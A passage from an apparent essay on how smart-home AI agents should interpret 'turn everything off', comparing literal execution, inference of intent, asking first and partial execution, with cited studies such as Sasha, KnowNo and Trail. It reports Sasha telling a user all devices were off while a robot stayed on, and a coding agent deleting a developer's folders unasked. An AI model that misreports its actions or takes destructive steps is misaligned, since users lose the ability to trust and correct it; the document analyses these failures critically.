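This is good advice, but whether it works depends on how the owner builds the list. If they name each device or use a Home Assistant label, a new plug stays out of the list until somebody adds it. If they target the whole garage to reach a lamp there, the action covers every entity in the garage, including a freezer plug added a year later.

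Some systems also make it hard for owners to define the word. The owner who started the "everything" thread found that Google reserved it, so a custom shortcut couldn't redefine it. Another user got around a similar problem by naming a group "entire house". A later contributor to beninsteon's thread thought Google would eventually recognize the synonyms too, and called the search for new ones "whack-a-mole". When thanghungkhi asked for help, somebody suggested a routine that would respond to "everything" by announcing that the command was invalid. That would protect the freezer, but the owner could no longer use the command at all.

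The reply works best as an argument about blame. If a resident exposed the concentrator's plug by mistake, that resident made the first error, but the agent still has to decide what to do next. Unlike a wall switch, the agent can detect the mistake, because it has the plug's name when it makes the call, and the name "Oxygen concentrator" strongly suggests that something is wrong with the setup.

The literalist still worries that an agent allowed to overrule the speaker about the concentrator might also overrule them about the space heater. That would be a real loss if the agent chose new exceptions each night, but a much smaller one if the exceptions were few and fixed, because a household can learn "everything except the concentrator" about as easily as "everything".

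## The case for inferring what the speaker meant

Many linguists and philosophers would say that the meaning of "turn everything off" is limited from the start, whereas a literalist treats every exception as something the agent adds. When somebody at a dinner party says "everyone is here", "everyone" means the guests. If "everything" works the same way, an agent that switches off the freezer has misunderstood the command, even if it seems to follow the words closely.

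### What "everything" ranges over

Words like "every", "most" and "no" are quantifiers, and the things a quantifier covers on a given occasion are its domain. Linguists call the narrowing of that domain by context "quantifier domain restriction". In a chapter of *Language in Context* (Stanley 2007), Stanley and the philosopher Zoltán Gendler Szabó discuss the example "Every bottle is empty". The speaker probably means every bottle in the room, or from a recent shopping trip, but certainly not every bottle in the universe. The words and grammar are the same each time, so context has to determine which bottles the sentence is about.

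The linguist Kai von Fintel makes the same point in *Quantifier Domain Selection and Pseudo-Scope* (1999), using a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. A listener knows exactly when each person who ever lived was having a good time, and somebody says "Everybody is having a good time". The listener still can't tell whether this is true without knowing when the speaker said it and which people they were talking about. Similarly, an agent could know every fact about the eleven devices in the example home and still not know which ones the command covers, because that depends on what the speaker meant.

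Von Fintel represents the restriction as an unspoken variable, C, which joins the noun. "Every freshman is from out of state" becomes

every [C and freshman] [is from out of state]

where C might be the students in a particular class. In the same style, "turn everything off" asks the agent to make this true:

for every x, if x is a device and x is in C, then x is off

The literal agent takes C to be all the devices it can control. This already limits "everything", since it leaves out the neighbors' lamps and any lamp in the house without a smart switch. The assistant that applied its owner's command to several other locations made C too large. Everyone puts some limit on "everything", so the literal agent and the inferring agent disagree only about where the limit is.

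Von Fintel has a good argument that people restrict the domain even when a sentence wouldn't be absurd without the restriction. Suppose two people are discussing a class, and one says "At least three women speak two Romance languages". This is plainly true of the whole world, but the other person can still reply that it's false, because they take it to be about the class, where all the women speak only one language.

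This affects how an agent should treat Plug 3. If listeners narrowed "everything" only when the literal reading was absurd, the agent could start with all eleven devices and remove the ones nobody could want off. It would switch off Plug 3 because it knows of no reason to spare it. If narrowing is an ordinary part of understanding a sentence, the agent should first work out which devices the speaker had in mind, and switch off Plug 3 only if it has some reason to think the speaker meant to include it.

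The agent also can't choose whichever C is convenient. If "everyone is having a good time" meant only that some group of people is having a good time, one cheerful person would make it true. An agent with the same freedom could switch off a single lamp and count the job as done. The context has to make the domain prominent, and the domain can change within a sentence. Von Fintel quotes an example from the philosopher Scott Soames, "Everybody is asleep and is being monitored by a research assistant", which doesn't imply that the assistant is asleep. Similarly, in "turn everything off and make sure everything's locked", the first "everything" means the appliances and the second means the doors.

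Theories differ on whether the literal reading is strictly a misreading. Stanley and Szabó argue that the restriction is part of what the sentence expresses in its context. The philosopher Kent Bach thinks the broader, literal reading is a genuine meaning of the sentence, from which the listener works out the narrower one the speaker was trying to communicate. A home agent has the same job under either theory.

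A more serious limitation is that Stanley and Szabó deliberately set aside what they call the "foundational" problem, which is to explain what in a context makes one set the domain rather than another. The designer of a home agent has to solve exactly this problem, so linguistics gives good reasons to think that C exists but little help in finding it.

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished between a statement's being true and its being a reasonable thing to say. In Stanley's example, Hannah knows that John was at the party. If she says that he was either at the party or at home, her statement is true but odd, because she is giving less information than she has. Grice thought that speakers should also avoid giving more detail than the listener needs, which helps explain why people don't usually mention exceptions that they take to be obvious. This answers the literalist's point that the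 speaker could easily have named exceptions.

Naming one exception can even mislead, because the listener may assume the list is complete. "Turn everything off except the freezer" seems more likely to include the oxygen concentrator than "turn everything off" does.

Grice's explanation, that speakers leave out what is obvious, doesn't cover devices the speaker has forgotten, though. Someone who doesn't remember that the concentrator is on a smart plug had no intention about it, so the agent can't recover one. It can only estimate what the speaker would answer if reminded.

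### The servant sent for soup meat

Lawyers have a much older version of this problem. In the 1830s Francis Lieber, a German-American legal scholar, imagined a housekeeper who hands a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber listed eight things the servant has to understand without being told. For example, the money is for the meat and isn't a present, and the servant should buy the kind of meat the family normally uses, go to the usual butcher or a convenient one, and bring back the change.

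Spelling out all eight wouldn't solve the housekeeper's problem, because each would need further explanation. An owner who adds "except whatever needs to stay on" to "turn everything off" has the same difficulty. Lieber's servant can fill in the gaps because he has lived with the family and knows what goes into its soup. A newly installed agent lacks that background, much like a servant on the first day.

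The Restatement (Third) of Agency is the American Law Institute's influential summary of US law on people who act for others. It says an agent may do what they reasonably understand the person they act for (the "principal") to want when they decide how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the agent should interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in their position would, given the context and the facts available to them. The Restatement doesn't count computer programs as agents, so the rule doesn't bind the software in the example home. It is still a useful standard because courts have had to apply it to many vague instructions.

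Under that standard, "everything" would be a weak justification for cutting the power to a plug named "Oxygen concentrator", because the agent can tell from the name what the plug powers. If the owner set up a nightly "everything off" in July, an agent that runs it in January should also take the frost into account. The Restatement's commentary also cautions agents against reading a general instruction as permission for acts with unusually serious consequences, since a principal would normally authorize those expressly.

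Under agency law, an agent who has good reason to doubt what an instruction means, and can reach the principal in time, should ask. If the principal is out of reach, the agent can act on a reasonable interpretation and isn't at fault merely because the principal meant something else. In the example home, the speaker is probably still within earshot, so the agent should ask if it has real doubt about the computer or Plug 3. Agency law therefore supports inference strongly for the lamps and the concentrator, where a reasonable person would have little doubt, and more weakly for the devices in between.

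### What a home agent can infer from

The easiest clue to use is the speaker's location. The microphone that picks up the command shows roughly which room they are in, and this is usually enough to work out what "turn off the light" means. Location is less useful for "everything", because somebody going to bed may give the command in the bedroom and mean the kitchen too.

Time of day is another clue. King, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *Sasha* that "get the house ready for my friends" calls for different actions at noon and at 9 p.m. Late in the evening, "turn everything off" probably means the speaker is going to bed, unless they work nights.

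An agent can also use the current state of the devices to infer what the speaker meant. The speaker probably means the lamps that came on at dusk, and probably doesn't mean a freezer that has run without a break for two years. Sasha, the assistant King and colleagues built, didn't take the current state into account. In their example, it could respond to "light it up a bit" with the same brightness every time, however bright the room already was.

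Sasha was one of the first home assistants to use a large language model for vague requests. It ran on models from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It chose devices by connecting the meaning of the command with the devices' names. It could therefore use a smart plug sensibly if the plug was named "humidifier_plug", but a name like "Plug 3" would have given it no clue about what the plug controlled.

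King and colleagues first put the command and a description of the home into a single prompt for GPT-4. They tried 40 vague commands in three simulated homes and asked 20 people to judge the resulting plans. When the home had suitable devices, the most common fault was including extra ones.

They then split the task into steps. Sasha first checks whether the home has any relevant devices, then selects the smallest relevant set, and then chooses their settings. After acting, it describes what it did and accepts corrections. With GPT-4, these steps cut the share of commands on which the system acted even though the home had no suitable device from 16% to about 1%. But the score for choosing relevant kinds of device, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose only from 0.63 to 0.64. The second result matters more for "turn everything off", because the home has plenty of devices to switch off and the difficulty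 is leaving out those that should stay on.

King and colleagues also invited seven people to use Sasha in a test home in their laboratory. One participant said she was heading out and asked Sasha to "please make sure everything is turned off". Sasha left the cleaning robot on but replied that all devices were off. She wanted the robot off in case something malfunctioned while she was away. Another participant said only that he was leaving for work. Sasha turned off the lights, television and music and started the robot, and he was pleased because he wanted the chores done while he was out.

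The two participants used different words, so this isn't a clean comparison. It does show that an agent can't tell what a person wants from the situation alone (somebody is leaving, and the house has a robot). The agent also needs to know something about the person.

### Learning from past commands

People who talk to each other regularly leave out more as their shared knowledge grows. In *PEC-Home*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether home assistants can understand such shortened commands. They used GPT-4o to generate 1,780 dialogues for a simulated nine-room home and imaginary users with 1,424 different personalities. Each dialogue starts with a command that specifies the room, device, operation and setting. The user then drops details in stages, until the last command amounts to "could you take care of the air conditioner tonight?"

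Some of the dialogues involve households of three people with different preferences. In others, one person's preferences depend on conditions in the home. A model passes only if it produces the exact operation the user wants. The table shows GPT-4o's results for the three-person households, first without examples or past dialogue, then with the three most similar past exchanges added to the prompt.

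| What the command includes | Correct without history | Correct with history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Room, device, operation and setting | 56% | 93% |
| Everything but the room | 5% | 93% |
| The device and a vague aim | 1% | 76% |
| The device only | 1% | 56% |

The low scores without history aren't really failures of reasoning. In one dialogue the user wants the air conditioner to come on at 7:13, which nobody could work out from a request to "handle" it. The scores with history are more informative. History supplies much of the missing information, but GPT-4o still got nearly half of the shortest commands wrong. It did slightly worse, at 51%, when the user's preference depended on conditions.

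Shan and colleagues also examined 100 errors made by a smaller model with access to the history. In 38 of them the model did not use the relevant past exchange, and in another 39 it left out the room or chose the wrong one. Adding irrelevant past commands to the memory tended to make the models less accurate. This is a concern for a real home, where most stored commands will be unrelated to the current one.

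The models in this test all date from 2024, so newer ones would probably make better use of the history. The shortest commands in PEC-Home name the device and leave the agent to infer the operation, whereas with "turn everything off" the agent has to infer which devices are meant. The results are good evidence that history helps, but they don't predict how often an agent would choose the right targets for "everything".

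*AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) describes a system that runs a small language model on an inexpensive computer in the home. The system stores a user's preferences and gives recent ones more weight. It first classifies each command as direct, indirect or ambiguous. "Time for bed" and "I'm leaving for work" count as ambiguous because people want different things at those moments. For an ambiguous command, the system presents its plan to the user, waits for approval or a correction, and stores the outcome.

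When the user later says something similar, AdaHome retrieves up to ten of these past commands and gives each a weight:

w = S³ × e^(−0.1t)

Here S is how close the old command is in meaning to the new one (1 if they are identical), and t is the old command's age in days. A command from a week ago has about half the weight of the same command from today. For each device, the system then estimates the probability that the user wants it on:

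P(on) = Σ wx / Σ w

where x is 1 if the device ended up on after that past command and 0 if it ended up off. This is a weighted vote, with the most similar and most recent commands counting most.

Lim and colleagues tested the memory on 30 artificial sequences of eight commands each. The user's preference stays the same in some sequences, changes temporarily in others, and changes permanently in the rest. They compared AdaHome with a system that adds past commands to the model's prompt.

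| Test | AdaHome | Past commands in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats a stable preference | 87.5% | 52.5% |
| Returns to normal after a one-time change | 80% | 10% |
| Adopts a lasting change | 100% | 30% |

Without memory, the system repeated a stable preference only 7.5% of the time. AdaHome took 2.6 commands on average to adopt a lasting change. If a household has regular habits, a few evenings of corrections might be enough to teach an agent what "everything" means at bedtime.

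However, none of the 90 single commands Lim and colleagues tested was to turn everything off, and none of the twelve devices was a freezer, a router or a medical machine. A second language model judged 89% of AdaHome's responses to ambiguous commands appropriate when the memory was turned off, but it accepted any sensible plan. For "time for bed", for example, it passed a plan that turned off two lights, though a speaker might also have wanted the heater off.

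The classification step is a weak point too, because it was right only 76% of the time. Lim and colleagues say that mistakes here mostly affect speed but can also change whether the system asks for confirmation. "Turn everything off" has a clear verb and appears to specify its targets, so the classifier might well treat it as a direct command, in which case AdaHome would act without showing anyone its plan.

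### Bedtime, work and a month away

Suppose the speaker in the example home gives the same command three times in one cold winter: at bedtime, before leaving for work, and before the whole household goes away for a month. A sensible person who knew the household might handle the devices like this.

| Device | Bedtime | Leaving for work | Away for a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamps | Off | Off, if nobody else is using them | Off |
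| Television | Off | Off, if nobody else is watching | Off |
| Space heater | Off | Off | Off |
| Oven | Off | Off | Off |
| Freezer | On | On | On, unless it is empty |
| Desktop computer | On | On | Off once the job is done |
| Central heating | On | On | On, but low |
| Router | On | On | On, if the alarm needs it |
| Alarm and camera | On | On | On |
| Oxygen concentrator | On | Off only if the patient has finished with it | Off, once the patient has left |
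| Plug 3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The space heater and the oven go off every time and the alarm always stays on, so an agent could get these right without knowing which occasion it was. The right action for the computer and the concentrator depends on facts that aren't in the sentence and may not be in the registry either. For the lamps and the television, it depends on whether somebody else is still at home, which a motion sensor might detect.

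Several devices also need more than a choice between on and off. The central heating should run at a lower temperature during the month away, and the computer should finish its job before it shuts down. AdaHome's preference memory records only whether a device was on or off, so it couldn't learn either behavior. A larger model could plan both, but its actions would be further from the words of the command and harder for the speaker to predict.

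### How inference goes wrong

Users often don't notice a wrong inference. The participant in the Sasha study noticed the robot because she was in the room with it. If an agent leaves the oven on as the household drives away and reports that everything is off, nobody has a reason to check. The false report is worse than no report, because a speaker who heard nothing might have looked at the oven on the way out. An unnoticed error also goes uncorrected, so the agent can't learn from it. AdaHome avoids part of this problem by storing only outcomes that the user has confirmed or corrected, but an agent that took silence as approval would learn to repeat its mistakes.

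Habits are also poor evidence about rare situations. Suppose the owner went away for a month last January, turned the computer off, and has since left for work hundreds of times with it on. Even if the wording were identical, AdaHome's formula would give last January's command less than a quadrillionth of the weight of one from today. The recent workdays would outweigh that command, and the computer would stay on. Old preferences should fade, as Lim and colleagues intended, but a command's age isn't a good guide to its relevance when the situation comes up once a year.

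AdaHome also reduces each command to a "core intent" of one or two words before comparing it with the stored ones, which lets it recognize that "movie night" and "let's watch a film" mean the same thing. But it could reduce "I'm leaving for a month" to "leaving" and lose "for a month", the part that matters most. A more capable agent would keep those words, and might find the trip in the owner's calendar. Without such a clue, an agent can't distinguish "turn everything off" on the morning of a long trip from the same command on a workday.

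Two occupants may mean different things by the same words. AdaHome's preference memory records a command's meaning, its date and the resulting device states, but not who spoke. If one resident always leaves the robot running and the other always turns it off, and they leave the house equally often, the formula will give a probability of about one half, which describes neither of them. The system could also mistake the disagreement for one person who keeps changing their mind.

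Recognizing voices would let an agent keep a separate history for each person, and the multi-user part of PEC-Home assumes that a system will select the right user's history. But this only helps the agent work out what the speaker meant. Someone leaving for work may really mean to turn off the television their partner is watching, and an agent that inferred this correctly would still annoy the partner. The sleeping patient has an even stronger interest in what gets turned off, and none of the speaker's stored preferences should outweigh it.

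### Every policy starts with an inference

Defenders of inference can reply that no agent avoids it. A literal agent has to infer that "everything" means the devices in this house and that the speaker was giving an order, which the owner who was only repeating a child's words was not. An agent that asks has to infer which devices to ask about, because few people would put up with eleven questions at bedtime. If it asks only "Should I turn the computer off too?", it has already assumed that the lamps should go off and the freezer should stay on. An agent that carries out only part of the command has to judge which devices are safe to switch, and an owner who writes an exemption list has to guess what people will mean by commands they haven't given yet.

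This reply doesn't remove the literalist's worry about predictability, because a household can't easily calculate a weighted vote over ten past commands.

The reply also doesn't show that an agent should act on its best guess without checking. In the example home, an agent that correctly infers bedtime gets all ten identifiable devices right, while the literal agent gets four. That result depends on guessing the occasion correctly, and some wrong guesses are much worse than others. If the agent assumes bedtime when the household is leaving for a month, it leaves the computer and the oxygen concentrator running, which wastes some electricity. If it assumes a month's absence when the speaker is going to bed, it switches off the concentrator while the patient is asleep.

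## The case for asking first

An agent that can't tell whether the speaker is going to bed or leaving for a month can ask. "Are you going to bed?" takes a couple of seconds to answer, and a "yes" tells the agent to keep the oxygen concentrator running. The agent can't be as certain by reasoning from the hour and the frost, because only the speaker knows what they are about to do. A short interruption also does far less harm than a serious mistake. The developer Gaubert would probably still have his unfinished work if his coding agent had listed the 29 folders before deleting them.

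The agent can also store the answer. If the speaker says on Monday that the computer should stay on overnight, the agent needn't ask again on later nights, at least until the household's habits change.

The speaker doesn't have all the missing information, though. They know whether they are going to bed, but they may have forgotten that the concentrator runs off a smart plug, and perhaps nobody in the house remembers what Plug 3 powers. The parent who thought "turn off the computers" was harmless would probably have said "yes" if the assistant had asked "Are you sure?" To be useful, a question also has to include information the speaker may lack, as in "That includes the oxygen concentrator. Should it stay on?"

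An agent needs a way to decide when it is unsure enough to ask, because one that asked about every command would be worse than a wall switch.

### How KnowNo decides to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Later researchers have built on it and used it as a comparison. A language model's confidence is often misleading, and a model that gives its answers a probability of 90% may be right only 70% of the time. KnowNo addresses this with a statistical technique called conformal prediction, which uses the model's confidence on a set of examples with known answers to work out how much confidence is enough.

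In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and the software adds E for an option that isn't on the list. The model then has to choose a letter, and KnowNo records the probability it gives to each one. (Comparing letters is fairer than comparing whole sentences, since a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.)

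Before any of this, the designer runs the model on N examples and gives each a score:

score = 1 − (probability the model gave to the right option)

A high score means the model had little confidence in the right answer. The designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks a target success rate, 1 − ε. The score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, is the cutoff q. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

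Suppose the designer of a home agent has nine examples, in which the model gave the right option probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The designer wants the agent to succeed 80% of the time. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-lowest score is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The agent therefore keeps any option with a probability of at least 0.30. Now somebody in the example home says "turn everything off", and the model produces these options:

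| Option | Probability | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Lamps, television, space heater and oven off | 0.55 | Yes |
| B. Those four and the computer off | 0.32 | Yes |
| C. Only the lamps and television off | 0.06 | No |
| D. All eleven devices off | 0.05 | No |
| E. Something else | 0.02 | No |

Two options are left, so the agent asks whether to turn off the computer as well. With a target of 70%, the position would be 7 and the minimum probability 0.45. Only A would be left, so the agent would act without asking.

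The method works because a new command drawn at random from the same mix as the nine examples is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It has at least an eight in ten chance of scoring no worse than the eighth example, and if it does, the right option is in the set. If people always answer correctly, the robot fails only when the right option is missing from the set.

This holds even if the model is bad at judging its own confidence, because a worse model asks more. Ren and colleagues tried KnowNo on a kitchen robot with a target of 85%. Using Google's PaLM 2 model, the robot planned correctly 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. When it couldn't ask, it planned correctly 62% of the time. With GPT-3.5, which they tested without the physical robot, the system also planned correctly 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of trials.

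Asking first takes a lot of questions, and longer tasks need more. In a test where a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's tastes, KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of trials. Asking raised the success rate from 38% to 74%, but "turn everything off" can involve eleven devices rather than three items.

The guarantee is also only an average, which is a more serious problem for the example home. If one command in a hundred affects medical equipment, an agent could get all of those wrong and still meet a target of 85%. The examples also have to come from the same mix as the commands the agent will receive. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks, and they imagined a robot collecting them from the people it lives with. Few households would label 400 commands, and examples from other people's homes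 may not include an oxygen concentrator.

### Asking at the wrong times

An agent could meet KnowNo's target and still ask about the wrong commands, because the guarantee covers only how often the right option is in the set. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. The instructions in each pair are nearly identical, but one leaves out a detail. For example, one asks for coffee in "a ceramic mug" and the other in "a mug", when the kitchen has several mugs.

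If KnowNo worked well on these tasks, it would usually keep more options for the vaguer instruction. With GPT-4 it did so in only 16% of pairs, and the best result for any combination of method and model was 44%. Most combinations either rarely asked or nearly always did. Telling the model to label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" usually gave more accurate predictions than the conformal methods.

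Ivanova and colleagues also reran KnowNo on its original robot tasks and got results close to the published ones. This suggests KnowNo had looked good partly because those tasks were simple, with three or four objects in view and one step to plan. A home with eleven devices is more like the harder test. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't show how well a current model would do.

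### Trail and the one-device path

*TRAIL* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) describes Trail, a newer system designed for homes that runs entirely on a local computer. Trail uses a "decision model", a language model that gives a probability to each option on a list instead of writing text. It takes its lists from the device registry, so it can't choose a device that doesn't exist.

For each command, Trail asks the model which room the user means, then which device in that room, then which operation on that device. It multiplies the three probabilities:

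c = p(room) × p(device) × p(operation)

If c is below 0.27, Trail refuses the command. Each list also includes "none", which takes probability away from the real options when nothing fits. Trail follows the best real option to the end, even if "none" scores higher at some step, and decides whether to refuse only once it has the full product. One doubtful step therefore doesn't make Trail refuse an otherwise clear command.

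For "turn off the bedroom lamp", the probabilities at the three steps might be 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98, which multiply to 0.84, so Trail acts. With 0.6 at every step the product is 0.22, and it refuses. But with 0.65 at every step the product is about 0.27, and it acts. If the probabilities are accurate, Trail will then carry out a command with only about a 27% chance of having interpreted it correctly.

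Masood and colleagues chose this threshold using a separate set of requests. Their scoring helps explain the choice, since they counted a wrong action and a needless refusal as one error each. In a home, wrongly switching off a freezer is a more serious error than wrongly refusing to switch off a lamp.

They compared Trail with a language model of the same size that they had trained to write device commands directly.

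| Test | Trail | Model that writes commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar homes and phrasing | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| Altered homes, device lists or wording | 85.3% | 69.8% |
| Missing device information, where refusal is correct | 88.5% | 24.5% |
| Requests that need memory of earlier ones | 75.6% | 42.5% |

The third row matters most here. When the registry didn't show whether a device could do what the user wanted, the other model usually acted anyway, while Trail usually refused. Trail typically responded in under a fifth of a second, so lamps can still respond quickly when the system checks for doubt first. It was less accurate when people described a goal instead of an action, as in "it is too bright in the kitchen", and got 70% of those requests right.

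In Trail's design, however, each path ends at one operation on one device, and none of the lists includes "all". Trail first splits a request into separate commands, but this step is for sentences like "dim the balcony light to 50% and make it 2 degrees cooler", which contain two. Masood and colleagues give no rule for expanding "everything" into eleven commands.

If Trail treated "turn everything off" as one command, it would have to pick a room. With four equally likely rooms, p(room) would be 0.25 at most, so the product couldn't reach 0.27 and Trail would refuse. That would protect the concentrator, but only because the system can't represent the request. If the model instead gave a high probability to the speaker's room, Trail might switch off one lamp and stop.

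A refusal isn't a question either, although a designer could use a low value of c as the signal to ask one. Similarly, Trail already asks which device the user means when a nickname they have taught it matches several.

### Adding harm to the calculation

KnowNo and Trail both measure uncertainty about what the user means, but neither accounts for the consequences of being wrong. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that the user wants a device off. With the cutoff from the example above, KnowNo would keep "off" and drop "on", which has a probability of 0.20. The 0.80 probability of "off" is also well above Trail's threshold. Both would switch the device off without asking, whether it was a lamp or a freezer.

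Some researchers have tried to account for safety. LAP, one of the methods in the AmbiK tests, multiplies each option's probability by a score that includes the model's estimate of whether the action is possible and safe. This makes the robot less likely to do something dangerous, but not necessarily more likely to ask. If the multiplication removes the dangerous option from the set and leaves one safe option, the robot carries that out without asking. That's the right result for the concentrator, but not if the speaker had a good reason for wanting the riskier action. Ivanova and colleagues also mention a 2024 extension of KnowNo that considers the risk of choosing the wrong action.

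They argue that people mind an obvious question less when it concerns safety. But their scoring expects a question only when the answer depends on personal preference, so a robot that asks which plate is safe to microwave loses marks.

Decision theory offers a more direct rule, which is to ask when the expected harm of acting on the best guess is greater than the cost of the question. Let p be the probability that the speaker wants the device left on. Then:

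expected cost of switching it off = p × (harm if wrongly off)

expected cost of leaving it on = (1 − p) × (harm if wrongly left on)

If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice is the option with the smaller expected harm. If that harm is still greater than the nuisance of asking, the agent should ask. The table below uses invented harms, with the nuisance of one question as the unit, and sets p to 0.2 for every device.

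| Device | Harm if wrongly off | Harm if wrongly left on | Expected cost of switching off | Expected cost of leaving on | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamp | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Switch off |
| Freezer | 200 | 1 | 40 | 0.8 | Leave on |
| Oven | 20 | 100 | 4 | 80 | Ask |

The agent is equally unsure about all three devices, but the rule gives a different result for each. The agent doesn't need to ask about the freezer, even though spoiling the food would be bad, because leaving it on for one night does almost no harm. Asking about the oven is worthwhile because turning it off by mistake would ruin somebody's dinner and leaving it on by mistake might start a fire. This weakens the case for asking about "turn everything off", since for many of the devices in the example home, one of the two mistakes would do little harm.

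Storing the answer, however, strengthens the case for asking. If one answer will hold for the next ten nights, the burden of the question is only 0.1 per night. It is then worth asking once about the freezer, and even about the lamp. The agent might save such questions for a quiet moment rather than ask someone who is trying to go to bed.

The rule also assumes that the answer will be correct and could change what the agent does. If nobody knows what Plug 3 powers, asking wastes time. The agent should instead measure the plug's power use or suggest that somebody look behind the furniture in the morning.

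Some questions are pointless because the state of the home already answers them. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that checks the state of the devices before it asks. If somebody says "turn on the lamp" in a room where one of two lamps is already on, the agent turns on the other. It asks "Which lamp?" only if both are off. The paper compares it on 50 tasks with SAGE, an earlier agent that often asked too much. The new agent completed 71% of the clear tasks without a needless question, compared with 43% for SAGE. Both agents handled 75% of the ambiguous tasks correctly, so the new one hadn't cut its questions by ignoring real doubt. In the example home, an agent that made the same check would never ask about an oven that is already off.

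### How to word the question

The agent could ask one question about the whole group instead of asking about each device, since most of those answers are obvious. "Are you going to bed or going out?" is a good question because the answer changes what the agent should do with several devices at once. "Do you want everything off?" only repeats the command, and "Turn off eleven devices?" is no better unless the speaker knows which eleven the agent would turn off.

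The agent could also propose a list for the speaker to correct: "I'll turn off the lamps, the television, the space heater and the oven, and leave the rest on. Should the computer go off too?" A speaker who agrees can just say "no", and one who is leaving for a month has a chance to say so. AdaHome, which learns from past commands, does roughly this for commands it classes as ambiguous. The risk is that "the rest" doesn't remind the speaker which devices will stay on. The agent could keep the list short by naming only the devices whose treatment might surprise the speaker.

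In *Enhancing smart home interaction through multimodal command disambiguation*, Calò and De Russis (2024) tested a system that used GPT-4 to detect ambiguous commands like "make my room cozy". The system showed the user a few possible interpretations, as text or generated pictures, and stored the choice for later. Thirteen people tried it on a fixed list of commands. On a five-point scale, they rated how well the result matched their intention at 3.9 for both formats, and its effectiveness at 4.0 for text and 3.7 for pictures.

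With only 13 participants, those differences mean little, and the comments are more useful. One participant thought text would work better when a command involves many devices, because a single picture "may not provide enough context". Two wanted to select more than one option. Others wanted to answer by voice, for instance when they were far from the screen. These comments apply to "turn everything off", where the right answer is a set of devices and the speaker may be away from the screen. Picking one of three pictures is a reasonable way to choose a mood, but someone correcting a list of devices needs to be able to change several items.

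The study didn't test that kind of command. Calò and De Russis instructed their detector to "ignore device ambiguity", so it checked for vague ideas such as "cozy", not for doubt about which devices the user meant. Each person took part in only one session, so the study can't show whether the stored choices led to fewer questions later.

Trail's memory can hold a preferred setting or a nickname for one device, but it has no entry for "at bedtime, 'everything' means these four", which is the answer the example household would want it to remember.

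### Asking without acting

In *SmartIntent*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a clarification step into a controller for homes and other buildings. For each request, a small language model fills in a form with a yes/no flag for "needs clarification", a message to the user, and a list of device actions. Software checks that the devices can perform the actions before it sends any of them.

The model had to choose between asking for clarification, answering a query and operating a device. On 2,000 test requests in Chinese, English and French, it chose correctly 64.0% of the time. After training on 1,000 examples, all in Chinese, it reached 86.8%, about the same as a model nearly seven times its size. This is encouraging for a household that wants to keep its agent off the internet, but the result may not carry over to other models. The same kind of training lowered another small model's score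 from 66.0% to 56.9%.

SmartIntent's form lets the system ask or act, but not both. If the model sets the flag and also lists actions, Wu and colleagues count the output as invalid. That makes sense for "turn off the lamp" in a room with two lamps, since there is nothing to do until the user chooses. But with a bulk command in the example home, doubt about Plug 3 would hold up the whole command. The lamps and the space heater would stay on while the user tried to remember what the plug was for.

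### When nobody answers

KnowNo's guarantee depends on somebody answering every question correctly, which Ren and colleagues list as a limitation. In a home, this assumption will often fail. A person who says "turn everything off" while pulling the front door shut is gone before the agent can reply. If the agent can't act until it has an answer, the oven will stay on in an empty house.

The agent therefore needs a default for when it gets no reply. It should choose the option with the lower expected cost in the table. Switching the oven off has an expected cost of 4, compared with 80 for leaving it on, so the agent should switch it off after a short wait. It should leave the freezer on. The rule in US agency law for a principal who can't be reached supports the same approach.

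An agent should not take silence as a "yes". If it asks "Shall I turn off the oxygen concentrator too?" and hears nothing, the most likely explanation is that nobody heard the question. The agent can say what it will do if nobody answers, as in "I'll leave the concentrator on unless you tell me otherwise" or "I'll turn the oven off in two minutes unless somebody is cooking". How long it waits should depend on the device. It can wait all night for an answer about the computer, but not about a space heater in an empty room.

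The agent could also send the question to the speaker's phone, but it would have to do this before switching off the router. It should also handle a late answer with care. If the speaker replies "yes, turn it off" at seven the next morning, somebody else may be using the device by then.

The agent may also get an answer from the wrong person. A microphone that picked up a father quoting his child can pick up a "no" from the television or the child. This hardly matters for a lamp, but with the concentrator, even a clear "yes" from the speaker shouldn't be enough to turn it off while the patient is asleep. The agent should leave it on and bring it up in the morning.

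## The case for acting on the safe part and reporting the rest

An agent can turn off the lamps while it is still unsure about Plug 3. In the example home, "Turn everything off" calls for eleven decisions, and doubt about one is a poor reason to delay the rest. Under partial execution, the agent switches off the devices that the speaker clearly meant and can safely do without, leaves the others alone, and tells the speaker which ones it left.

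On most nights this agent would switch off the same devices as an agent that infers what the speaker meant. An agent that infers bedtime concludes that "everything" meant four devices, so it has nothing more to report. With partial execution, the agent accepts that the speaker may have meant the other seven too, and lists them as still on. A wrong guess about whether this is bedtime or the start of a month away is therefore easier to correct, because a speaker who is leaving will hear that the computer is still running and can ask the agent to turn it off too.

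### The spoken report

In the example home, the agent switches off the lamps, television, space heater and oven, then says: "The lamps, television, space heater and oven are off. I've left the computer on because it's in the middle of a job, and Plug 3 because I don't know what it powers. The freezer, heating, router, alarm and oxygen concentrator are on too."

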